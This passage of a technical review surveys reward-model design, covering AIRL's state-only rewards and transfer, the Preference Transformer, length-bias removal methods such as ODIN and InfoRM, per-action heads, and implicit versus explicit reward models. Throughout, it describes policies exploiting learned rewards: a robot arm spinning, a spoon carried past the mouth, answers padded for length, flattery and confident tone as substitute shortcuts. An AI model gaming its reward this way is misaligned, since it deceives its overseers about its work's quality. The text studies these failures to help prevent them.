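The third test changed the robot's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" demonstrated running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with the remaining legs, scoring 130.3 averaged over five runs. A policy trained on the state-action reward failed to move forwards, as did one copied from the original ant by GAIL, which imitates an expert without recovering a reward. The GAIL policy scored −58.8. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the state-only reward transferred but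 achieved only about 41% of that score.

The state-only restriction has a cost when the dynamics stay the same. Fu and colleagues also compared the two versions on ordinary imitation tasks, with 50 demonstrations each:

| Task | State-action AIRL | State-only AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
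| Half-Cheetah | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 |

The state-only version performed worse on all four tasks and scored about half as much on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The standard versions of such tasks include a torque penalty, which a state-only reward cannot represent directly. This may explain the drop, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

AIRL's networks may also have contributed to the transfer results. In the maze and ant tests, g was a linear function and h was a two-layer network. A linear g has limited capacity to represent complicated shaping, so a designer who replaces it with a large network may not get the same results.

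### Later challenges to the method

Other researchers had trouble getting AIRL to work. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) re-implemented and extensively tuned it, but AIRL reached only 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and at most 1% on three other robot tasks. Their own method needs no h and learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. It reached between 63% and 98% of the expert's return on the same tasks.

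On the disabled ant, Ni and colleagues' method scored 141.1 and an older method with a state-only reward scored 145.5, both close to AIRL's 130.3. This suggests that the benefit comes from the state-only input rather than the details of AIRL, although Ni and colleagues did not run state-action versions for comparison.

AIRL's poor results may be due to the training algorithm. Ni and colleagues replaced the original algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses data from earlier versions of the policy. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reusing data makes the updates noisier and interferes with recovering the reward. They recommend learning the reward with PPO, which uses only data from the current policy, and then training the new policy with SAC, where data efficiency matters more.

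They tested this on three changes to the maze and two to the ant's legs, with five seeds each. In all five cases, the recommended combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC led to poor policies. A reviewer who sees a state-only reward fail to transfer should therefore check the training algorithm before blaming the inputs.

The theory in the same paper is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues consider the linking condition too restrictive and hard to verify, so they instead require the rank of P − I to be one less than the number of states. Here P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the best policy, and I is the identity matrix. They use random matrix theory to show that large random environments almost always satisfy this condition.

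But the two-room building is a counterexample. Its matrix has rank 2, as the condition requires for three states, yet the reward of 2, −1 and −3 fits the demonstrations as well as the true reward does. The proof averages the equations for different actions into one equation per state, which discards information about how the actions differ. So the experiments support the choice of algorithm, but the rank condition does not guarantee transfer.

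### Learning from more than one environment

A designer can also resolve the ambiguity with data. If the expert had demonstrated the task both before and after the two actions swapped effects, the action-dependent reward would have failed to explain the second set of demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) cites earlier proofs that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. The reward can then keep actions as an input.

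Their contribution is an algorithm that chooses where to collect demonstrations. It first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly selects the environment where a demonstration would add the most information. An environment is informative about some part of the reward if changing that part would change the expert's behaviour there. Shaping doesn't change the expert's behaviour within a single environment, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal it.

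In experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the designer knows how random the expert's choices are. If the assumption about the expert is wrong, the error grows in proportion to how far the expert is from optimal.

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) instead changes the trunk. It uses two encoders, one to represent the dynamics and one to represent the goal, and trains each to ignore what the other represents. The paper reports successful transfer to new combinations of dynamics and goals on simulated control and robotics tasks, using limited data from the new combination. The method therefore applies when a designer can get some data from the new setting, whereas AIRL needs none to learn its reward.

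### Adding up the steps of a clip

The reward models described so far score one step at a time, but people often judge a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues' method scores a clip by adding up its step rewards. This assumes that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action (the Markov assumption) and that every step counts equally.

Suppose the robot should rinse its cloth before wiping the table, and the state does not record whether the cloth is clean. If two clips contain the same steps in a different order, summing the rewards for each step gives both clips the same score, so the model will predict a 50% chance that either one is preferred, however much training data there is.

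*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) relaxes both assumptions. Its network first processes the clip in order, so the reward for each step can depend on everything up to that step. A second layer processes the whole clip and assigns each step a weight. The weights add up to 1, so the clip's score is a weighted average of the step rewards.

For example, suppose a robot gets step rewards of 1, 1, −2 and 1 in one clip, where the −2 is for breaking a cup. In a second clip it does nothing and gets 0 at every step. With a plain sum, the clips score 1 and 0, so the model predicts that people prefer the first clip 73% of the time. If the steps are instead weighted 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the first clip scores −1.1 and the prediction falls to 25%.

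But Kim and colleagues do not use the weights when they train a policy. The policy receives the unweighted reward for each step, so in this example it would earn 1 for the run with the broken cup and 0 for doing nothing. The network could therefore predict people's choices correctly and still train the policy to break cups. They suggest using the weights in policy training as future work.

### What the tests of the Preference Transformer found

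Kim and colleagues compared three reward models on recorded data from simulated robots. One scored each step separately. Another used an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, so each reward depended on history, but all steps' rewards counted equally. The third was the Preference Transformer. The researchers themselves judged pairs of three-second clips, using 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset. They also repeated the tests with labels from a script that always picked the clip with the higher sum of true rewards.

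| Tasks and labels | True reward | Separate steps | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation, human | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Maze navigation, scripted | 58.8 | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Hopping and walking, human | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Hopping and walking, scripted | 84.4 | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm, human | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm, scripted | 78.6 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

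The scores are averages over eight runs of each task. The robot arm scores are success rates, and for the other tasks 100 means expert performance.

The results on hopping and walking fit the idea that people do not judge behavior by simply adding up its steps. The Preference Transformer barely beat the step-by-step model on scripted labels but led by 21 points on human labels. However, about 18 of those points come from one of the four datasets, where the step-by-step model averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.

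The maze results are harder to interpret. The Preference Transformer had a large lead even on scripted labels, which follow the plain sum exactly, so some of its advantage must come from something other than a better model of human judgement. Kim and colleagues suggest that history helps it learn a reward that guides the policy better. Network size could also matter, because the step-by-step model was a small two-layer network. But access to history was not enough on its own, since the LSTM, which Kim and colleagues enlarged to match the Preference Transformer, did only slightly better than the step-by-step model on human labels in the maze.

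Kim and colleagues gave a clearer demonstration, using 300 human comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do double backflips. The task requires memory, and a reward based only on the current state and action failed because it cannot count rotations.

### Learning a hidden memory from labels on whole runs

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, use a different kind of label, the total reward of a run. They treat the problem as multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a group of items and the model must infer what each item contributed. Their model keeps a hidden state as a memory, updates it at every step, and computes the step's reward from the state, the action and the memory.

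In one of their five tasks, an agent has to pick up a key before a treasure zone gives any reward, but the state contains only the agent's position. They compared a model without memory to three LSTM designs:

| Design | Error on whole runs | Error on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, sum of step rewards | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts and sums step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
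| As above, with the current step also passed straight to the head | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The LSTM that predicts only the total was the most accurate on whole runs, but its single-step errors were about ten times those of the best design. The researchers had to calculate its step rewards by subtracting successive predictions of the total, and its training did not penalize errors in those differences. Choosing a model only by its accuracy on whole runs would therefore have produced a poor reward for training a policy.

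Because the current step is passed straight to the head, the memory only has to store what happened earlier. This also made the memory easier to interpret. In the key task, plots of the two-number memory showed separate clusters for having and not having the key.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the learned memory as an extra input. With the best design, the agents performed close to agents that received the true reward and the true hidden information, and outperformed them on two tasks. Agents that received the true reward without the hidden information performed poorly, since an agent that doesn't know whether it has the key can't decide whether to fetch it, however accurate its reward is.

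All the labels in this study were synthetic. Randomly swapping labels between runs reduced accuracy, but on nearly every measure the best design stayed more accurate than the memoryless model with perfect labels until at least 30% of its own labels were swapped. Human errors are often systematic, so random swaps represent them only to a limited extent.

### Questions that decide the choice

The evidence favours a state-only reward when people care only about the results and the dynamics will change after training, for example because the robot will work in new rooms or with worn motors. If the dynamics will stay the same, restricting the reward to states can lower performance for no benefit, as it did on Half-Cheetah.

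**Do people care about the action itself?** If they care about energy use, the designer can add the battery level to the state. Adding a copy of the motor command instead would bring back the original problem. In the two-room building, "the robot is in room A" and "the robot just took action a" are always true together during training, so the demonstrations cannot show which one the reward should depend on. If the reward must depend on actions, it is safer to use demonstrations under several sets of dynamics. A designer can also give each action its own output, which a later section covers.

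If a person can't judge a step without knowing what came before, the missing information may be a single fact, such as whether the robot has rinsed its cloth. Adding that fact to the state is simpler than training a model to infer it from the history, and easier for a reviewer to check. A history-dependent model is more useful when the designer can't list the relevant facts in advance.

A policy that doesn't receive the same history as the reward model may be unable to act on the reward. Supplying the history can also cause problems. When Kim and colleagues gave the policy the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input, the Preference Transformer's average maze score fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They suspect this happened because they had not retuned the training settings.

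**Will a history-dependent reward have to work under new dynamics?** A model can infer actions from a history, such as a motor command from two successive positions, so the guarantee for state-only rewards no longer applies. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Early and colleagues tested their models after a change in dynamics.

The effect of history on a person's judgment may not be part of the goal. Early and colleagues note that a learned memory may represent a fact about the world, such as whether the agent has the key, or a quirk of the person judging, such as giving too much weight to how a clip ends. A policy should respond to the fact but not exploit the quirk. In principle, the Preference Transformer could capture such quirks in its importance weights and leave them out of the policy's reward, but its training doesn't ensure this separation.

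## Keeping length and other shortcuts out of the score

A reward model can receive the right inputs and still base its score on the wrong ones. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a public set of assistant conversations in which people chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. A rule that always picks the longer answer would therefore match people's choices 66% of the time, while an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters matched them 70.1% of the time.

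A shortcut is a feature that accompanies quality in the training data but isn't what people value. It does little harm while the two go together, but a policy trained to raise the score can separate them, because padding an answer is much easier than improving it. If a reward model adds 1 to the score for every 100 words, 300 words of padding add 3, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose the padded version 95% of the time.

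### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Simulated robots give the clearest evidence, because researchers can write down the true reward and compare the learned reward with it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied tasks that included moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They took an expert policy, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and used the true reward to label every pair of the resulting runs. Their largest set had 324 runs, which make 52,326 pairs. They trained a small reward network on the pairs, then used its rewards to train a policy.

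| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher total than the better one, so the problem was the reward rather than the policy's training. The reaching arm folded itself up and spun. In the training runs, high joint speeds had been correlated with slightly higher reward, and the network extended this trend to speeds far outside its data. Its activation functions were piecewise linear, the kind that Leike and colleagues had warned about. The test pairs came from the same mix of expert and random behaviour as the training pairs, so they couldn't reveal the error.

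The reaching model's inputs included joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates, none of which it needed. Tien and colleagues call these distractor features. Removing them all improved the policy drastically, and the more the researchers left in, the worse the policy did. This is a good argument for a hard restriction on inputs, but removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because the shortcut was in an input the model did need, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, so the model learned that moving further in that direction was always better, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

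Leaving out a necessary input was worse. In a separate feeding test, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model could not observe the food. A policy missing the same input still succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

Using a larger network did not reliably fix the problem either. Tien and colleagues measured how far the rewards learned by a smaller and a larger network were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The larger network's reward was closer on states like those in the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). More data helped in Half-Cheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. In itch scratching, more data and a larger network both failed, and performance improved greatly only when the researchers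 added an input that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched.

All of these labels came from the true reward, so human error cannot explain the failures. When the researchers simulated people who choose with some randomness, test accuracy stayed high but the policies got much worse.

### A separate head for length

For language models, Chen and colleagues train a reward model with a separate length head, then discard that head. The trunk turns a prompt and answer into a representation φ. A quality head computes r_Q = w_Q · φ, a length head computes r_L = w_L · φ, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores.

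Since both heads are linear, the sum equals (w_Q + w_L) · φ, which a single head could compute just as well. The preference data therefore can't determine how to split the score. A second term in the loss does this:

length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across a training batch. The lowest possible value is −1, where the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head has no correlation with it. A third term pushes the two weight vectors towards a right angle:

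loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ_L × (length loss on chosen answers + length loss on rejected answers) + λ_O × |w_Q · w_L|

Chen and colleagues set both λs to 1. They also normalize the weights, because training could otherwise reduce the extra terms by shrinking w_Q to zero. Training the length head alongside the quality head probably helps, since the length head can account for whatever length predicts, making the quality head less likely to learn a proxy for length.

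| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality head only | 0.01 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanished, and accuracy fell by about one point. But when people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head still picked it less than half the time. One possible reason is that these pairs are harder. Another is that the loss measures correlation across a whole batch, while people compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that score 0 and 1. The correlation between score and length is exactly zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. This can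 happen because comparisons within a prompt don't change if a constant is added to all of that prompt's scores. A designer should therefore also check the correlation within each prompt.

To test policies, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's. GPT-4 itself tends to rate longer answers higher, so they compared policies at equal average length. At every length from 210 tokens upwards, the best policies trained with ODIN beat the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model. This held for two reinforcement learning algorithms, even though the ordinary reward model's policies were trained with length penalties, capped rewards and a larger tuning budget. Eight students who rated answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's. The experiments had no gold reward, so they don't show where overoptimization would begin.

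ODIN assumes that quality and length are unrelated, which is wrong when an answer is longer because it is complete. If someone asks how to reset a router, an answer that leaves out a step is shorter and worse. ODIN would penalize a head that fully rewarded completeness, because its scores would correlate with length. The fall from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people chose the longer answer may partly reflect this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some recent reward models overcorrect and penalize verbosity. It also cites earlier work in which attempts to remove length bias overcorrected and hurt later performance.

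### Squeezing the representation

ODIN works only on a shortcut that the designer can name and measure. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to avoid this requirement with an information bottleneck, a stage between trunk and score that makes it costly to pass information on. For each number in the representation, the trunk outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Training draws a random value from that normal distribution, and a small network turns the drawn values into a score. The loss is

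loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + β × (KL(chosen) + KL(rejected))

Each KL term measures how far an answer's distribution is from a fixed normal distribution that is the same for every answer. If the fixed distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cost of one number is

½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A number with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every answer incurs no penalty and carries no information. One with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats. The model therefore keeps a piece of information only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty, whose weight is set by β.

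The bottleneck relies on the assumption that anything irrelevant to people's values is also useless for predicting their choices. Length breaks this assumption because it does predict choices. It also takes little capacity to pass through the bottleneck because it is a single number, and no part of the loss trains the model to drop it. In theory, the bottleneck should work best at removing details that fit individual training pairs by accident.

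The results fit this reading. Miao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimize policies against proxy reward models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and scored the policies with a gold model of 7 billion. With an ordinary proxy of the largest size, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising throughout the tested range, even when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. InfoRM also did much better than an ordinary proxy when the policy trained on prompts from a different dataset.

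They then trained on real human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the policies. Against a policy that used an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, InfoRM's policy won 49.0% of comparisons and lost 19.5% on helpfulness prompts, and won 38.5% and lost 26.3% on prompts from another source. These comparisons did not control for length, so they can't show whether the length bias is gone.

The squeezed representation can also help detect overoptimization. Most of the answers that GPT-4 flagged as overoptimized were far from the starting policy's answers in this space. Miao and colleagues built an index by grouping the new policy's answers into clusters, multiplying each cluster's size by the distance from its centre to the nearest starting answer, and summing the results. With an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between 600 and 700 training steps. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling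 for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports the same separation using a distance measure that accounts for the spread of the starting answers. The check could miss a policy that exploits a shortcut while its answers stay close to the starting ones.

### Separating out what ignores the prompt

A reward model can lower its loss without using the prompt, because each pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, took answer pairs that an open reward model had trained on and rescored them with other prompts from the dataset. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values, so the model would often score the same answer higher even when the prompt was about something else.

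They split the reward into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

For a pair of answers, let Δr be the score gap for a given prompt. The prompt-free gap Δr₂ is the number that makes this average over prompts come out even:

average of σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂) = ½

Suppose the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one with its own prompt and 1 point higher with another, and the two prompts have equal weight. Then Δr₂ is 2, because σ(3 − 2) and σ(1 − 2) average to ½. The prompt-related gap for the original prompt is the remaining 1. In general, each prompt's weight depends on how likely it is to produce the two answers. When that likelihood can't be computed, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others.

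The reward model keeps its single head and the Bradley-Terry loss, so the method changes training but not architecture. The split only determines which pairs to train on. Pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap go into the next update, and the others return to the pool, where they can be reconsidered a limited number of times. If the model has started to score long answers higher, the next update will contain more pairs in which people chose the shorter one.

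Mao and colleagues tested this on a dataset where they had made the chosen answer longer in 80% of pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. With an ordinary preference dataset and an 8-billion-parameter trunk, accuracy rose from 72% to 82%. When they used reward models to pick the best of 32 answers, the win rate rose from 35.8% to 44.7% on a benchmark that adjusts for length, and from 45.1% to 48.3% without the adjustment. But picking the best of 32 shifts the output distribution by only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, so this is a mild test of overoptimization.

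The method treats a strong preference that doesn't depend on the prompt as a prejudice. Some of these preferences are legitimate, because gibberish and abuse are bad answers to almost any question. Training less on pairs that contain such answers could in principle make the model worse at scoring them, although accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions rose from 67% to 81% with the 8-billion-parameter trunk. The opposite error, leaving a real shortcut uncorrected, is harder to avoid. For example, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion depends on the prompt, so the split would count it as prompt-related and the method wouldn't correct it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may not be a sum of two such parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part as the score.

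### Other shortcuts remain

Removing one known shortcut usually leaves others. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods such as ODIN generally handle a single bias, which researchers must identify first. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several more that are easy to count, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words that overlap with the prompt.

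Correcting one shortcut can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated shortcuts, correcting one redirects the policy's optimization to the rest. It identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements for length. A similar shift can happen while the reward model trains. When length already predicts which response in a pair was preferred, the model learns little else from that pair. Once the designer removes length, the model has to learn from other features and may reward a confident tone instead. Combining several reward models doesn't solve this if they all share the shortcut.

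Length can also affect the score when answers are graded against written checklists instead of by a reward model trained on preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of such checklists in which items that required an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them.

Newer methods target many shortcuts at once. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) replaces correlation with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. For example, a score that is high for very short and very long answers can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the representation into factors sufficient to predict the reward and factors for irrelevant attributes such as length. This division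 still needs an assumption about which factors belong in each group. To make this point, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof, for generative models, that unsupervised learning can't separate such factors without assumptions about both the model and the data.

A useful test changes the suspected shortcut while holding quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* does this with mathematics questions, where a correct answer stays correct whether it is terse or padded to hundreds of words. Extra words alone should never make a reward model score a wrong answer above a correct one. To test a model whose length bias has been removed, the designer should add pairs in which the short answer is wrong because it skips a necessary step.

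## Giving each action, token or step its own score

Most of the reward models described so far produce one score for whatever they receive. A network can also produce several scores at once, one for each action the policy could take. Suppose the cleaning robot can wipe, carry or wait. One design feeds the room and the chosen action into the network and gets a single number back. Another feeds in only the room and gets three numbers back, one per action:

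r(s, a) = w_a · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the trunk's representation of the state, and each action a has its own list of weights, w_a.

Giving each action its own output is fast, because running the network once scores every action. But the designer has to list the actions in advance, and a new action has no output. The head also has no information about which actions are alike. A network that takes the action as input can score an action that wasn't in its training data, provided its description resembles descriptions that were.

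### How a label for one action affects another

Suppose the trunk is fixed and represents the current room as (1, 2), and all the head's weights start at zero. A person gives action 1 a score of 1, and training takes one step just large enough to fit this label.

With separate outputs, action 1's weights become (0.2, 0.4), so its score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. Action 2's weights and score stay at zero.

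Now suppose the action is an input instead. The head receives (1, 2, 1, 0) for action 1 and (1, 2, 0, 1) for action 2, where the last two numbers indicate the action. The same label moves the four weights to one sixth of (1, 2, 1, 0). Action 1 again scores 1, but action 2 now scores 5/6, even though it has no label.

This spillover helps if the actions are wiping with a cloth and wiping with a sponge, but hurts if they are putting a cup down and dropping it. Hidden layers can learn to tell such cases apart, given enough labels. The linear model in this example can't do this properly, because each action adds the same amount to the score in every room.

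The outputs are isolated from each other only when a label is about a single action. A comparison between two actions in the same state changes the weights of both outputs. Separate outputs also don't solve the transfer problem in the two-room building, since the output for action a would still learn to score a highly in the hall.

### Deep TAMER

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) trained a network with one output per action to predict live human feedback. A person rated an agent's behaviour as it played the Atari game Bowling, and the agent always took the action with the highest predicted rating. Because people take time to react, each rating counted towards actions from roughly 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier.

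The trunk was a convolutional network that compressed the two latest game screens, 51,200 numbers, into 100 numbers. The researchers trained it beforehand to compress and rebuild screens from random play, then froze it. Two layers of 16 units followed, and then four outputs, one each for do nothing, up, down and bowl. The action only selected which output counted as the prediction, and the training error flowed back through that output alone.

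The trainable part had 1,920 weights, not counting constant terms. Only 64 of these were specific to an action (16 for each), and all the actions shared the other 1,856. A rating for "bowl" therefore left the output weights for "up" unchanged, as in the example above, but it could still change the score for "up" by changing the shared layers.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents ended with higher scores than their trainers. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same time.

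These results are good evidence for learning from live feedback, but not for separate outputs. The original TAMER method, which uses a linear reward model, failed at the same task, but Warnell and colleagues had also given it separate weights for each action. Deep TAMER also used a different loss and reused old feedback. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) later combined the feedback predictor with an agent that also learned from the environment's reward, but it compared algorithms and did not vary the head. A controlled test of the two designs in reward learning is hard to find.

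### Evidence from text games

The closest evidence comes from value learning, in which a network predicts the total future reward that follows an action. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, He, Chen and colleagues (2015) compared three network designs on two text games. The player chooses from a short list of written actions, with at most four in the first game and nine in the second. For the second game, they also tested the trained networks on actions that two people had reworded.

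| Design | Saving John | Machine of Death | Machine of Death, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action as input, one output | 7.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| One output per place in the list | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Separate networks for state and action | 18.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

The numbers are average final rewards for the largest networks. Taking the action as input was slightly better in one game and slightly worse in the other, and results varied a lot between runs. The comparison is also not a clean test of per-action outputs. The researchers shuffled the list of actions each time, so each output stood for a position in the list rather than a particular action.

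The model that clearly performed best encoded the state and the action as separate vectors and scored the pair by their inner product, φ(s) · ψ(a). This has the same form as a per-action head, except that a network computes each action's weights from its description instead of storing them separately. Similar descriptions can then get similar weights, which would explain why rewording the descriptions reduced performance so little. Performance dropped when He and colleagues fed both vectors into a further network instead of taking the inner product.

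### A language model has one output per token

A language model that predicts the next token is built like the per-action head, with tokens as the actions. Its last layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by the hidden representation gives that token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

An implicit reward model reads its reward from these probabilities:

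r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is a reference model (usually the same model before training) and β is a fixed number. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models on comparisons, produces this kind of reward as a by-product. An explicit reward model, the ordinary kind, applies one linear head to the hidden representation of the finished response: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

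Implicit and explicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, but earlier studies found that implicit ones tend to generalize worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

Suppose a prompt has four possible one-token answers, "yes", "sure", "no" and "nope", and the only training pair has "yes" as the preferred answer and "no" as the rejected one. The trunk is fixed. In the implicit model, training changes only the rows for "yes" and "no". The table shows the result when training raises the score of "yes" by 0.5 and lowers that of "no" by 0.5, with β = 1. For the explicit model, suppose the hidden representation is a single number for agreement (1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −1 for "no" and −0.9 for "nope") and training raises the head's weight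 from 0 to 0.5.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| no (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| sure (not in training) | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.45 |
| nope (not in training) | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.17 | −0.45 |

Both models fit the training pair equally well. The explicit model also ranks "sure" above "nope", because its trunk represents "sure" much like "yes". The implicit model gives "sure" and "nope" the same reward. It even lowers the reward for "sure", because the probability of "yes" has risen and the probabilities must add up to 1.

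### The learning dynamics and the theorem

Razin and colleagues worked out this effect for responses of any length, assuming a fixed trunk. After one small training step on a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, an explicit model's reward for some other response changes by

η · g · h(other) · [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)]

where η is the learning rate and g is the strength of the push from the Bradley-Terry loss. The tokens matter only through the hidden representations, so a paraphrase with a similar representation gets a similar change in reward.

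For an implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the other response with a token in a training response. Each pairing contributes the inner product of the hidden representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0] − p − q + overlap

p is the probability of the other response's token in the training token's place, and q is the probability of the training token in the other token's place. The overlap is the dot product of the two next-token probability distributions. Pairings with the chosen response are added, and those with the rejected response are subtracted.

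The coefficient is positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, especially when each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. In the example, the overlap is 0.30, so ρ is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4 for "sure" paired with "yes", and −0.2 for "sure" paired with "no". Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.2, so the reward for "sure" falls.

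The paper's theorem on unseen tokens assumes that the trunk is fixed, all training responses are one token long, both models can fit the training data and the learning rate is small enough. Under these conditions, an implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 50% on any pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, however long it trains and however good its trunk is. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every unseen pair that the widest-margin separator of the training pairs ranks correctly. This separator is the linear head that leaves the largest gap between chosen and rejected responses for its size. The explicit model's guarantee therefore depends on the trunk. If "sure" and "nope" had nearly the same representation, the explicit model could fail as well.

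### Tests with paraphrases and translations

In practice, developers usually train the trunk too, and responses are longer than one token. Razin and colleagues therefore trained every weight in their experiments.

In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four hand-written answers that agreed were always preferred to four that disagreed. With four small language models, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' fell to about 2%.

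An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, and the wording of the answers may explain part of this. Both reworded agreeing answers start with "My", as do two of the four original disagreeing answers, so training would have lowered the probability of that opening. This fits the account of token-level cues, but it also made the test unusually hard.

The larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. One set of reward models trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on 1,000 pairs of solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat test responses and translated them into French and Spanish.

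| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
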